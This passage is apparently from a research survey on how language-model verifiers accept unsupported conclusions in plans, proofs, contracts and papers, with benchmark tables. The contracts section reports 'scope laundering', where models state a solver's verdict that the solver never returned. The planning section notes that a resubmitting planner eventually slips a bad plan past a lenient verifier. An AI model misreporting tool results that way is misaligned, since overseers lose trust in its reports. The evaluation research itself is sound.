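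The opposite-fact test can show that a listed fact did not affect the verdict, but it can't find an unlisted fact that did, because nobody will think to deny it. A designer can partly address this gap by guessing the likely repairs in advance and ruling them all out in one version of the item, for example with "nobody can change or cool the ice packs on the way".

Yang and Wang's results suggest that some models tend to miss flaws while others notice and repair them. Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them on their first runs. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". The older Sonnet 5 more often ran the right check but drew the wrong conclusion, as it did on 14 of the 30 flawed problems. A program that checks only for the word "solved"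 would not distinguish these two kinds of failure. Other AI models classified the replies, and no human expert has checked the classifications.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The car must be at the car wash to be washed, but the question doesn't say so. A model that approves of walking has either overlooked this hidden constraint or assumed that the car is already there.

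One group of researchers argued that counting how often a model says "drive" is misleading, because a model that always prefers the car would score perfectly without considering the constraint. They first tested seven open-weight models by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash in every phrasing. The constraint had some influence, but the answer depended mostly on distance. In most models, the curves showing how preference changed with distance had nearly the same shape for both trips, with the car wash curve shifted towards driving. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched to driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for coffee.

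CORE is a set of 100 scenarios about everyday choices, each written in four versions. In the first, a hidden constraint applies. In the second, a small edit removes the constraint and so reverses the better choice, while changing the length by at most two words. The third states the constraint openly, and the fourth adds an irrelevant clause of matching form. Human raters had to confirm that the edit reversed the preferred choice, and the final set excludes 41 of the 141 candidate scenarios. In July 2026, ten models answered each of the 400 prompts seven times, always choosing between two options.

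| Model | Correct, constraint applies | Correct, constraint removed | Pairs right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 75.1% | 64 |
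| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 41 |

The last column uses each model's most common answer to each version. Every model did worse when the constraint was removed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it ranks first on the usual measure. It ranks fourth on pairs because it often acted on constraints that weren't there, which is equivalent to failing the 36-hour vaccine plan.

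The original weakness also remained. In the 16 scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, the models chose correctly 73% of the time when the constraint applied, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. CORE asks models to choose an action, not to check somebody else's plan, so these percentages don't apply to verifiers, but the problem with counting only one kind of item applies to both tasks.

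That problem affects studies of prompts. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reported gains on the car wash question from a structured prompt called STAR, using one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 20 runs per condition. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 runs with STAR alone, but in at most 30% of runs when STAR was part of a longer prompt. Both studies used only the version of the question in which driving is correct, so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would also have scored 100%.

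CORE tested three more general prompts on four of its models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. It measured their effect by *selectivity*, the rate at which a model picks the option the constraint favours when the constraint applies, minus the rate at which it picks that option when the constraint doesn't apply. This is the same calculation as the share of sound plans passed minus the share of broken plans passed. Selectivity fell in six of the 12 combinations of prompt and model. Only one gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests, a small increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it was prompted to break down the goal.

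Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied, but made it act on absent constraints 5 percentage points more often. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, had a much worse effect. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but barely changed its accuracy when the constraint applied.

On an older set of 500 prompts by the same researchers, listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score, the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten runs, from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from prompts without a hidden constraint. On prompts with one, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The two sets differ in several ways, so their results may disagree for more than one reason. In the older set, removing the constraint often meant rewriting the question, for instance so that the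 person was collecting a gift card from the car wash counter.

Graders can also distort paired results if they make more mistakes on one version than on the other. Madiraju's first scoring rule missed 21.3% of the items in which the unsupported premise was usable but only 4.0% of those in which it wasn't, which hid part of the effect he was measuring. In CORE, GPT-5.4 graded answers using a note that described the hidden constraint, and it was given the same note for both versions of a scenario. In the versions without the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes on the 480 answers in the test.

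## How often do verifiers accept conclusions the text does not support?

The best measurements of how often verifiers accept unsupported conclusions come from tests on arithmetic solutions, logical proofs, contracts and research papers, and the results seem to contradict each other. One small model accepted almost 99% of solutions that lacked a required step, while the best model on a benchmark of policy papers found 99% of the planted errors.

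### Solutions with a missing step

Madiraju gave worked solutions to school arithmetic problems to four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He left some solutions intact. In others, he deleted a required step or added a plausible but invented supporting fact. Each model had to decide whether the answer followed.

| Judge | Failed, solution intact | Failed, step deleted | Failed, fact invented |
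|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The four judges passed between 78% and 98.7% of the solutions with a deleted step. Gemma-4-26B's result is the most informative because it failed hardly any of those with a deleted step, yet it was not approving everything, since it failed far more solutions with an invented fact than intact ones. It still passed about 71% of the solutions with an invented fact.

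Madiraju describes his rates for deleted steps as a measure of insensitivity to omitted steps, and they should not be read as false acceptance rates. Suppose eggs cost $3 for a box of 12 and a cook needs 60. A full solution divides 60 by 12 to get five boxes, then multiplies five by $3 to get $15. If someone deletes the division, the solution still has five boxes costing $15, and any reader can see where the five came from, so a judge deciding whether the answer follows can reasonably pass it. To test for more than insensitivity to omitted steps, Madiraju suggests telling the judge that every step must be present.

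The small judges' results are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B answered VALID to almost everything. The experiment had no solutions with plain arithmetic errors, so we can't tell whether a small judge that passed a gap overlooked it or passes most solutions regardless. The results also don't show that larger judges are better at catching invented facts, because Gemma-4-26B comes from a different family than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran on different software in a compressed form.

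Madiraju had expected judges to excuse invented facts more readily than missing steps, because models answering questions in his other experiments often calculated with made-up premises. The largest judge instead excused missing steps more readily. He suggests this is because a judge can see an invented fact in the text but can find a missing step only by working out the full solution.

Neither kind of altered solution quite reproduces the mistake of the vaccine verifier, which itself supplied a depot that the text didn't support. A judge that accepts an invented fact has failed to check someone else's claim, and when a judge fills in a deleted step, the step is usually a calculation that the problem supports.

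### A rule that the proof never cites

A program can check whether a step in a logic problem follows. *LogicGraph* contains 900 artificial problems, each with a list of facts and rules and a conclusion to prove. Models write their proofs in numbered steps and list the facts, rules and earlier steps that each step uses.

One of these problems is the source of the uncited rule mentioned earlier. It is Rule 5: if the conditions "Operational" and "Dispensers" both hold, then so does "Controlled". A proof by Qwen3-235B-A22B, with its thinking mode on, derives "Controlled" by citing Rule 5 and the facts it needs. A proof by another model, QwQ-32B, derives it from "Operational" and "Dispensers" alone. In symbols, the difference is

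Operational, Dispensers, (Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled) ⊢ Controlled

Operational, Dispensers ⊬ Controlled

where ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

The benchmark's evaluator checks a step by having a language model translate it into the notation of Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, using only what the step cites as assumptions. Prover9 then tries to derive the step's conclusion. It also checks whether the final conclusion follows from the premises used in the whole proof. Prover9 accepted the step that cites Rule 5 and rejected the one that doesn't. The language models that directly judged the proofs accepted both steps.

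*LogicGraph* describes this as a bias towards filling gaps, but the judges did not need to invent anything. Rule 5 was on the problem's list, so "Controlled" does follow from what the problem provides. Their verdict is wrong if the task is to grade the written proof, but it does no harm if the task is to find out whether the conclusion holds. In the vaccine example, the equivalent would be a prompt that mentions a refrigerated van and a plan that relies on the refrigeration without mentioning it. A verifier should pass that plan, though requesting a clearer one would be fair.

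Language-model judges can also reject valid conclusions. In another step, the proof has established that at least one of two conditions holds and that each rules out "Infected", so it concludes in a single move that "Infected" is false. Prover9 confirmed that this step is valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp marked it invalid when acting as the judge. When the same model only translated the step for Prover9, the result was correct.

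Translation followed by Prover9 was more reliable overall than language-model judges, as measured by agreement with human annotators. Three judges agreed with the annotators on 77.3% to 87.2% of steps and 71.5% to 83.9% of whole proofs, even though they had reference solutions. Translation followed by Prover9 reached 97.6% to 98.8% on steps and 94.9% to 95.2% on whole proofs without them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the annotators on 77.3% of steps as a judge and 98.8% as a translator, so the gain came from using Prover9 to check the steps.

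These figures combine false acceptances with false rejections, so they don't show which was more common. The annotators were four graduate students who were also co-authors. The test also favours translation, because a model wrote the problems from Prover9 formulas and the translator saw examples of formulas beside their English versions, advantages that few plans offer.

### Contracts that leave the question open

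Contracts are a harder test because they are not written for theorem provers. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on passages from real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage, the premise P, with a hypothesis H. The hypothesis is *entailed* if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning no situation could make P true and H false. It is *contradicted* if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, meaning P and H cannot both be true. Otherwise it is *neutral*. For a verifier, these labels correspond to pass, fail and undetermined. A model that labels a neutral hypothesis entailed has accepted a conclusion the text does not support.

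In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues label this neutral, because it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The passage doesn't include that fact, but many readers would assume it without noticing.

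The items come from ContractNLI, a dataset whose labels reflect how people ordinarily interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of them under the strict definitions and changed 109 labels, including 71 from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral. They then wrote close variants of some neutral hypotheses, changed so that the passage settled them, which brought the total to 610 items.

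Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for chance agreement using the formula (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.627, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 49% of the items by chance. Most disagreements were over whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled them.

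Some of the final labels are debatable. One passage covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues label as neutral the hypothesis that confidential information may include things said aloud, because the passage does not state that speech is a form of disclosure. But everyone knows that it is, so a verifier could safely assume it.

The models received the annotators' guidelines as their prompt, including the instruction to "rely only on the premise". In a separate test, each model translated the premise and hypothesis into logic and wrote code for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The percentages below are shares of all items.

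| Model | Neutral called entailed: model alone | Neutral called entailed: with Z3 | Entailed called neutral: model alone | Entailed called neutral: with Z3 | No valid code for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 15.6% |
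| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 28.7% |

Without the solver, every model labeled neutral hypotheses as entailed more often than it labeled entailed ones as neutral. The table understates the false acceptance rate on neutral items because many items weren't neutral. The paper's figures put the neutral share at either 48% or 59%. On that basis, DeepSeek accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the neutral hypotheses, Claude between a third and just over two fifths, and Llama more than half.

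Some of this leniency may be ordinary legal reading. Of the 400 relabelled items, 71 (18%) were entailed under ContractNLI's original labels but neutral under the strict ones. That is close to the rates for GPT-OSS and Claude, so by the strict standard those two models were about as lenient as the dataset's original annotators. This suggests that the models were making assumptions people also make, though they would still be too lenient for someone who needs a strict check.

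Z3 reduced this error for every model, though some of the reduction came from items on which it gave no answer. If a model's code still failed after three attempts at repair, Wang and colleagues counted the item as invalid, so it could not be a false acceptance. The opposite error rose for all five models. Z3 treats anything missing from the formulas as open, including links that any reader would make. Overall accuracy fell for four of the models, in DeepSeek's case from 68.4% to 45.3%. It rose only for Claude, from 63.1% to 74.5%. (The solver errors that the paper lists for Claude and Llama do not add up to their overall error rates, so those two rows are less certain.)

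The solver also can't prevent a model from inventing facts during translation. One contract required either party to return all materials on request, and the hypothesis was that the recipient might keep some information even after returning or destroying it. The translation added permissions and obligations missing from the passage. Z3 checks what follows from the formulas it receives, so it would treat an invented clause like any other. The translation prompt may have contributed to this, since it included an instruction to write out the assumptions that apply in legal contracts. When Wang and colleagues used the same prompt but asked for a label directly, all five models labeled neutral hypotheses as entailed more often than they did with the plain guidelines.

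In a further test, the models had to write the formulas and then predict the label the solver would return. Claude scored 83.0%, higher than with Z3 itself. But models often reported that a hypothesis was entailed or contradicted when Z3, run on the same formulas, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without the invalid cases). So even a correct label that seems to come from a solver may rest on the same informal reading as any other label.

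### Flawed proofs that experts would fail

Many false acceptances of contract hypotheses count as false only under a very strict standard. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a more forgiving one. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university mathematics problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. The experts could accept an unstated step if it was trivial to a specialist. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed one small oversight but no actual error.

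The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. It passed 74.1% of all the proofs, so about one in six of those it passed was flawed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, the highest false rejection rate of the seven. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs.

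These flawed proofs included some with only one small, contained error, which scored 0.75. But the errors also included missing assumptions, which are the subject of this report. One problem concerned the dual of a graph drawn on a plane, which has a point for each region of the drawing and a line across each edge. The correspondence that the problem asked about holds only if the original graph is connected, meaning all in one piece. An expert gave 0.5 to proofs that did not state this condition, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one such proof 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound".

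Claude's explanation doesn't mention connectedness, so Claude may have missed the gap or filled it. The false acceptance rates in *QEDBENCH* don't separate these two cases either.

The judges also had to give a score before explaining it, so they could not write out a check first. This restriction does not fully explain their leniency. Gonzalez and colleagues examined runs in which judges could write a critique, and found that they often identified a substantial flaw and still gave a passing or overly generous score. Asking a simple pass-or-fail question did not remove the leniency either.

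Giving judges a stricter marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, helped only a little. GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate fell to 34.4% and Llama's to 72.1%. DeepSeek's fell to 35.1%, but its false rejection rate rose to 16.1%. The experts had not used the stricter scheme, so some of these extra rejections may have been correct under it.

How readily models fill gaps varies by subject. In combinatorics, Llama's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts, by 0.14 and 0.15. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the harsher scores to standard calculations, where specialists accept unstated steps but the models require them to be written out. The same model can therefore penalize a harmless omission in one proof and overlook a missing condition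 in another.

### Near-perfect detection of planted errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *Verifying the Verifiers*, which measures how well models find errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. They catalogued such errors in CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark from it. The benchmark's main measure is *recall*, the share of known errors that a verifier finds.

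In tests on papers with one planted error each, the best models in February 2026 found about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% for early reasoning models about eighteen months before. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't regard the problem as solved. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, and the models' confidence scores are too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the review. The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error in the catalogue, so the 99% figure doesn't apply to other kinds.

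The drop on papers with several errors may matter less than it seems for a verifier that only has to pass or fail a plan, because finding one broken step is enough to fail it. Missing a second broken step matters when somebody repairs the first and assumes that the plan now works.

### Why both results can be true

The models' age and size explain part of the difference. On CRED, recall rose from about 30% to 99% as newer models appeared, so a change of model alone can produce a gap as wide as the one between these studies. Madiraju's largest judge had 26 billion parameters, and the contract study included a model with only 8 billion. None of these studies tested Codex 5.6 Sol on contracts or university proofs, so its false acceptance rate on them is unknown.

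Newer models still have difficulty with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. Models found nearly all of the errors in his first set, so to make the test harder he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. The best system on the final version, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

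In one of these cases, Litvak had removed the paper's statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. No system asked about this, though a good reviewer would have asked for the missing statements. They are more like the missing holding time in the vaccine plan than the missing division in the egg problem, because a reader couldn't work them out from the rest of the text.

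Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, and a language model decided whether each system had found them, with only a few spot checks. Seven cases are also too few to estimate a rate for omissions. Still, his result is consistent with that of Madiraju's largest judge, which caught inserted facts much more often than deleted steps, and Litvak tested far more capable models.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones authors make themselves. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on 100 mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected. Even with the findings of eight runs combined, the verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several other errors per paper, though some of these could be real mistakes that the authors never noticed. An earlier benchmark of errors in scientific papers, *When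 AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), found a best recall of 21.1%. The two benchmarks cover different material, so comparing them doesn't show how much models improved, but the newer one suggests that authors' own errors were still hard to find in 2026.

Results also depend on the task. A model asked to find errors gets credit for naming one, but a model asked for a verdict must also judge the error serious enough to fail the work. Some of the *QEDBENCH* judges described a serious flaw and then passed the proof. Yang and Wang similarly saw models state what was wrong with an engineering problem and then solve a corrected version. Those models would have done well on a test of recall, and the vaccine verifier might have too, since it noticed that the boxes ran out six hours early.

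A search for errors also tends to produce many comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 71 planted errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct, though some probably were, because the original papers had flaws too. A verifier that failed every plan it commented on would have excellent recall but would also reject nearly all the sound plans. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did assess whether reported errors were real, but with an older model than the one that reached 99%.

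No single false acceptance rate can describe verifiers in general. Gupta and Joshi concluded from their survey that whether a verifier leans towards accepting or rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it. They compared only the direction of the errors across studies, not their size, because the models and standards differed too much.

If these findings apply to plans, a current model should usually detect that 24-hour boxes won't last a 30-hour drive, because both figures are given. It is less likely to flag the omission when the prompt doesn't specify how long the boxes last.

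## How well do verifiers judge whether a plan reaches its goal?

The clearest evidence comes from plans written in a formal language, because a program can simulate every step and determine whether the plan works. Researchers can then compare a model's verdict with the program's result.

### Formal plans

A formal planning problem starts from an *initial state*, a list of everything that is true at the beginning. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. The *goal* lists what must be true at the end.

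In Blocksworld, a standard toy problem, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. Suppose that block C sits on block A, block B stands next to them, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B, and the plan has three steps:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Pick up A.
3. Put A on B.

The first step works, leaving A clear and C in the hand. The second step requires A to be clear and the hand to be empty, but the hand still holds C. The plan therefore fails at step 2, and the plan checker VAL would report that. Putting C on the table after step 1 would fix the plan. This repair is so natural that a reader may make it without noticing, but the plan doesn't include it.

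A plan can also fail even when every step's preconditions hold. If the hand lifts C off A and puts it on B, both steps work, but A is still on the table. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a plan as *executable* if each step is possible when it is reached, and *valid* if the plan also achieves the goal. The 24-hour vaccine plan is executable but not valid, because the driver can carry out every step and still deliver warm vaccine.

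### GPT-4 checking its own solutions

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and checked them itself. If it rejected a plan, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. According to the plan validator VAL, 45 of the final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them (84%). It had rejected only one of the 55 valid plans.

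A larger study by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, two of whom also worked on the previous one, had GPT-4 judge solutions to four kinds of problem (*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, ICLR 2025). In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may have the same colour. The other two were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as an action called "succumb" that requires "pain".

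| Problem | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The verifiers in these results were not consistently lenient. In Blocksworld the two error rates were similar, but in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld GPT-4 rejected almost everything, so its low false acceptance rates there don't show that it judged well. It approved five of the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans, and two of those five were invalid.

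GPT-4 also invented facts, but often ones that counted against a solution. When it judged 100 correct colourings, at least 72 of its critiques mentioned a connection that wasn't in the graph. Typically it claimed that two points of the same colour were connected. A verifier that invents facts can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient.

The Blocksworld figures in the two studies, 84% and 18.6%, look inconsistent, but much of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. In the earlier study, GPT-4 stopped as soon as it approved a plan, so most of the bad plans it caught gave way to new ones and never entered the count. If a verifier passes a share f of bad plans and sees n bad plans in a row, the chance that it passes at least one is

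1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 18.6% and n at 15, that chance is about 95%. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the checks are independent, and repeated attempts at one problem aren't. Still, it shows that if a planner can resubmit until a plan passes, even a verifier that catches four out of five bad plans will probably pass one eventually.

Mistaken rejections also hurt performance. When GPT-4 used its own verdicts to decide whether to try again, its success rate at graph colouring fell from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, the rate rose from 40% to 55%, but it reached up to 87% when VAL checked the plans instead.

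### Newer models on formal plans

Later models made much better use of their own checks. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop at Google DeepMind with models from October 2024. Their prompt made the model go through a plan action by action.

| Problem set, Gemini 1.5 Pro | First plan | Own checks | Perfect checker |
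|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The first and last rows use a majority of five checks, and the others use a single check. The last two columns show that the model's mistakes as a checker lowered results by about two percentage points on the smaller Blocksworld problems and about 13 on the larger ones. Unlike GPT-4, the model did not reject everything on Mystery Blocksworld.

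The remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were therefore biased in opposite directions, though the prompts and problems also differed. Bohnet and colleagues also saw large gains with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but none on Blocksworld with the small open model Gemma 2 27B.

Models have since become far better at writing formal plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, given half an hour per task, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 dropped to 152.

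Several of these plans were more than 200 steps long. A model could hardly write one without tracking what each step requires and changes, so it can probably check one too. But Corrêa and colleagues checked the plans with VAL and didn't ask the models to judge them. Their results therefore don't show how often a current model accepts a flawed plan, or how it would handle a plan whose preconditions nobody has written down.

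### Plans in ordinary language

Plain English is not the main obstacle. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described their planning tasks in prose and checked the answers against a hidden formal version. The prose included every precondition, for example that a server "must have available space" before it takes on more work. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks.

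The same models could declare a task unsolvable, but did so in fewer than 10% of their attempts at unsolvable tasks. They almost never gave up on a solvable task, so they leaned heavily towards assuming that some plan would work. This rate doesn't apply to current verifiers, because the four models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and were writing plans rather than judging them.

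Everyday plans leave out most preconditions. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives an example of a robot's plan for making tea: check the timer, heat water, prepare a cup, pour the tea, add sugar, stir, pour the tea again, and serve. The plan has no step for putting tea in the cup. The paper's system reads the plan a few steps at a time and would add a tea bag and remove the second pouring.

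This is useful if the robot is about to make tea, but it doesn't establish whether the original plan reaches its goal. The verifiers described so far pass or fail a plan, whereas this system is meant to repair its gaps and return a better one. Grigorev and colleagues scored the system by how closely the repaired plans matched reference plans, which doesn't show whether it would have passed the originals.

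*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. Judge models looked for errors in human-written plans for household tasks. DeepSeek-R1 found 62–68% of the errors, and 98–100% of the errors it reported were real. Llama 4 Scout found 75–81%, and 89–93% of its reports were correct. OpenAI's o4-mini found 90% in its best pairing with a planning model.

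Converting these figures into false acceptance rates requires knowing how many errors each plan contained. Suppose a judge has a two-thirds chance of finding any given error and fails a plan whenever it finds one. It would pass only about one in 240 plans with five errors, but a third of plans with a single error, like the vaccine plan.

A verdict on an ordinary-language plan may also change when the same judge grades it again. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini graded the same set of GPT-5.4's plans three times. The measured success rate differed between gradings by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven kinds of task, and by 12 points for plans to meet friends around a city. Unlike the vaccine verifier, GPT-5-mini had a reference answer to compare each plan with.

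Even reference answers can depend on an unstated assumption. Some tasks asked for a trip through several cities with a set number of days in each. In the answer key, a travel day counts as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. Scored against this key, GPT-5.4 solved about 5% of the trips and Gemini 3 Flash 98%. A gap that large probably reflects the counting rule more than the ability to plan.

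The most direct test of the vaccine verifier's mistake would give a model a list of goals and a free-text plan with one deliberately broken step, then ask whether the plan meets the goals. A search found no published study that does this, though one may exist. In formal tests, the correct answers are known for certain, but the rules state every precondition, so the model never has to decide whether it may assume a depot. The household studies do involve unstated preconditions, but they measure how many errors a model finds or how well it repairs a plan. Together, these tests and studies show that models can follow the consequences of stated rules and often notice gaps, but not how often a current model would pass a free-text plan because it had filled a gap itself.

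### Asking whether the plan will work

The wording of the question can matter as much as the model. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests had been denied under rules for computer access and US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it is refused again because of the home.

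Acting on an explanation can reverse a denial only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the denial. Here the reasons are {assets} and {home}, and the explanation covers only {assets}. The explanation resembles a plan whose steps are each sensible but together don't reach the goal.

Three judge models each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. Arunkumar compared the ratings with the actual rules using *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this study, it is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that works higher than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

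| Judge | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on it work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked about the reasons, the judges rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5, and their ratings barely separated useful advice from useless advice. They also judged poorly whether the reasons were true, but judging this perfectly would hardly have helped. Even an exact calculation of whether an explanation named a true reason scored 0.49, because true reasons were common in both useful and useless advice.

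The question about the outcome worked far better for two of the judges. GPT-6 Luna still scored 0.97 when that was the only question it was asked. Its rating of overall quality was less accurate when requested alone (0.89) than after the question about the outcome (0.94), so answering that question first apparently improved the rating.

AUROC measures how well a judge ranks explanations, regardless of the score needed to pass. A judge that gave every working explanation a 5 and every useless one a 4 would have an AUROC of 1, but if a 4 counted as a pass, the judge's false acceptance rate would be 100%.

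The study's definition of "working" is also generous. An explanation counts as working if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if the explanation never mentions that change. In a separate test, Arunkumar prompted three small models to tell people what to change, then applied exactly those changes. When an explanation counted as working, its advice succeeded only 59–64% of the time.

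The result suggests asking a plan verifier about the goal rather than the steps. A verifier could easily answer yes to "Are these steps reasonable?" for the 24-hour vaccine plan, since packing cold boxes and leaving early are both reasonable. A better question is "If the driver does exactly this, will 300 doses reach the clinic by noon on Friday without getting warmer than 8 °C?" The word "exactly" may matter because it rules out an unplanned stop at a depot, but Arunkumar didn't test the question without it.

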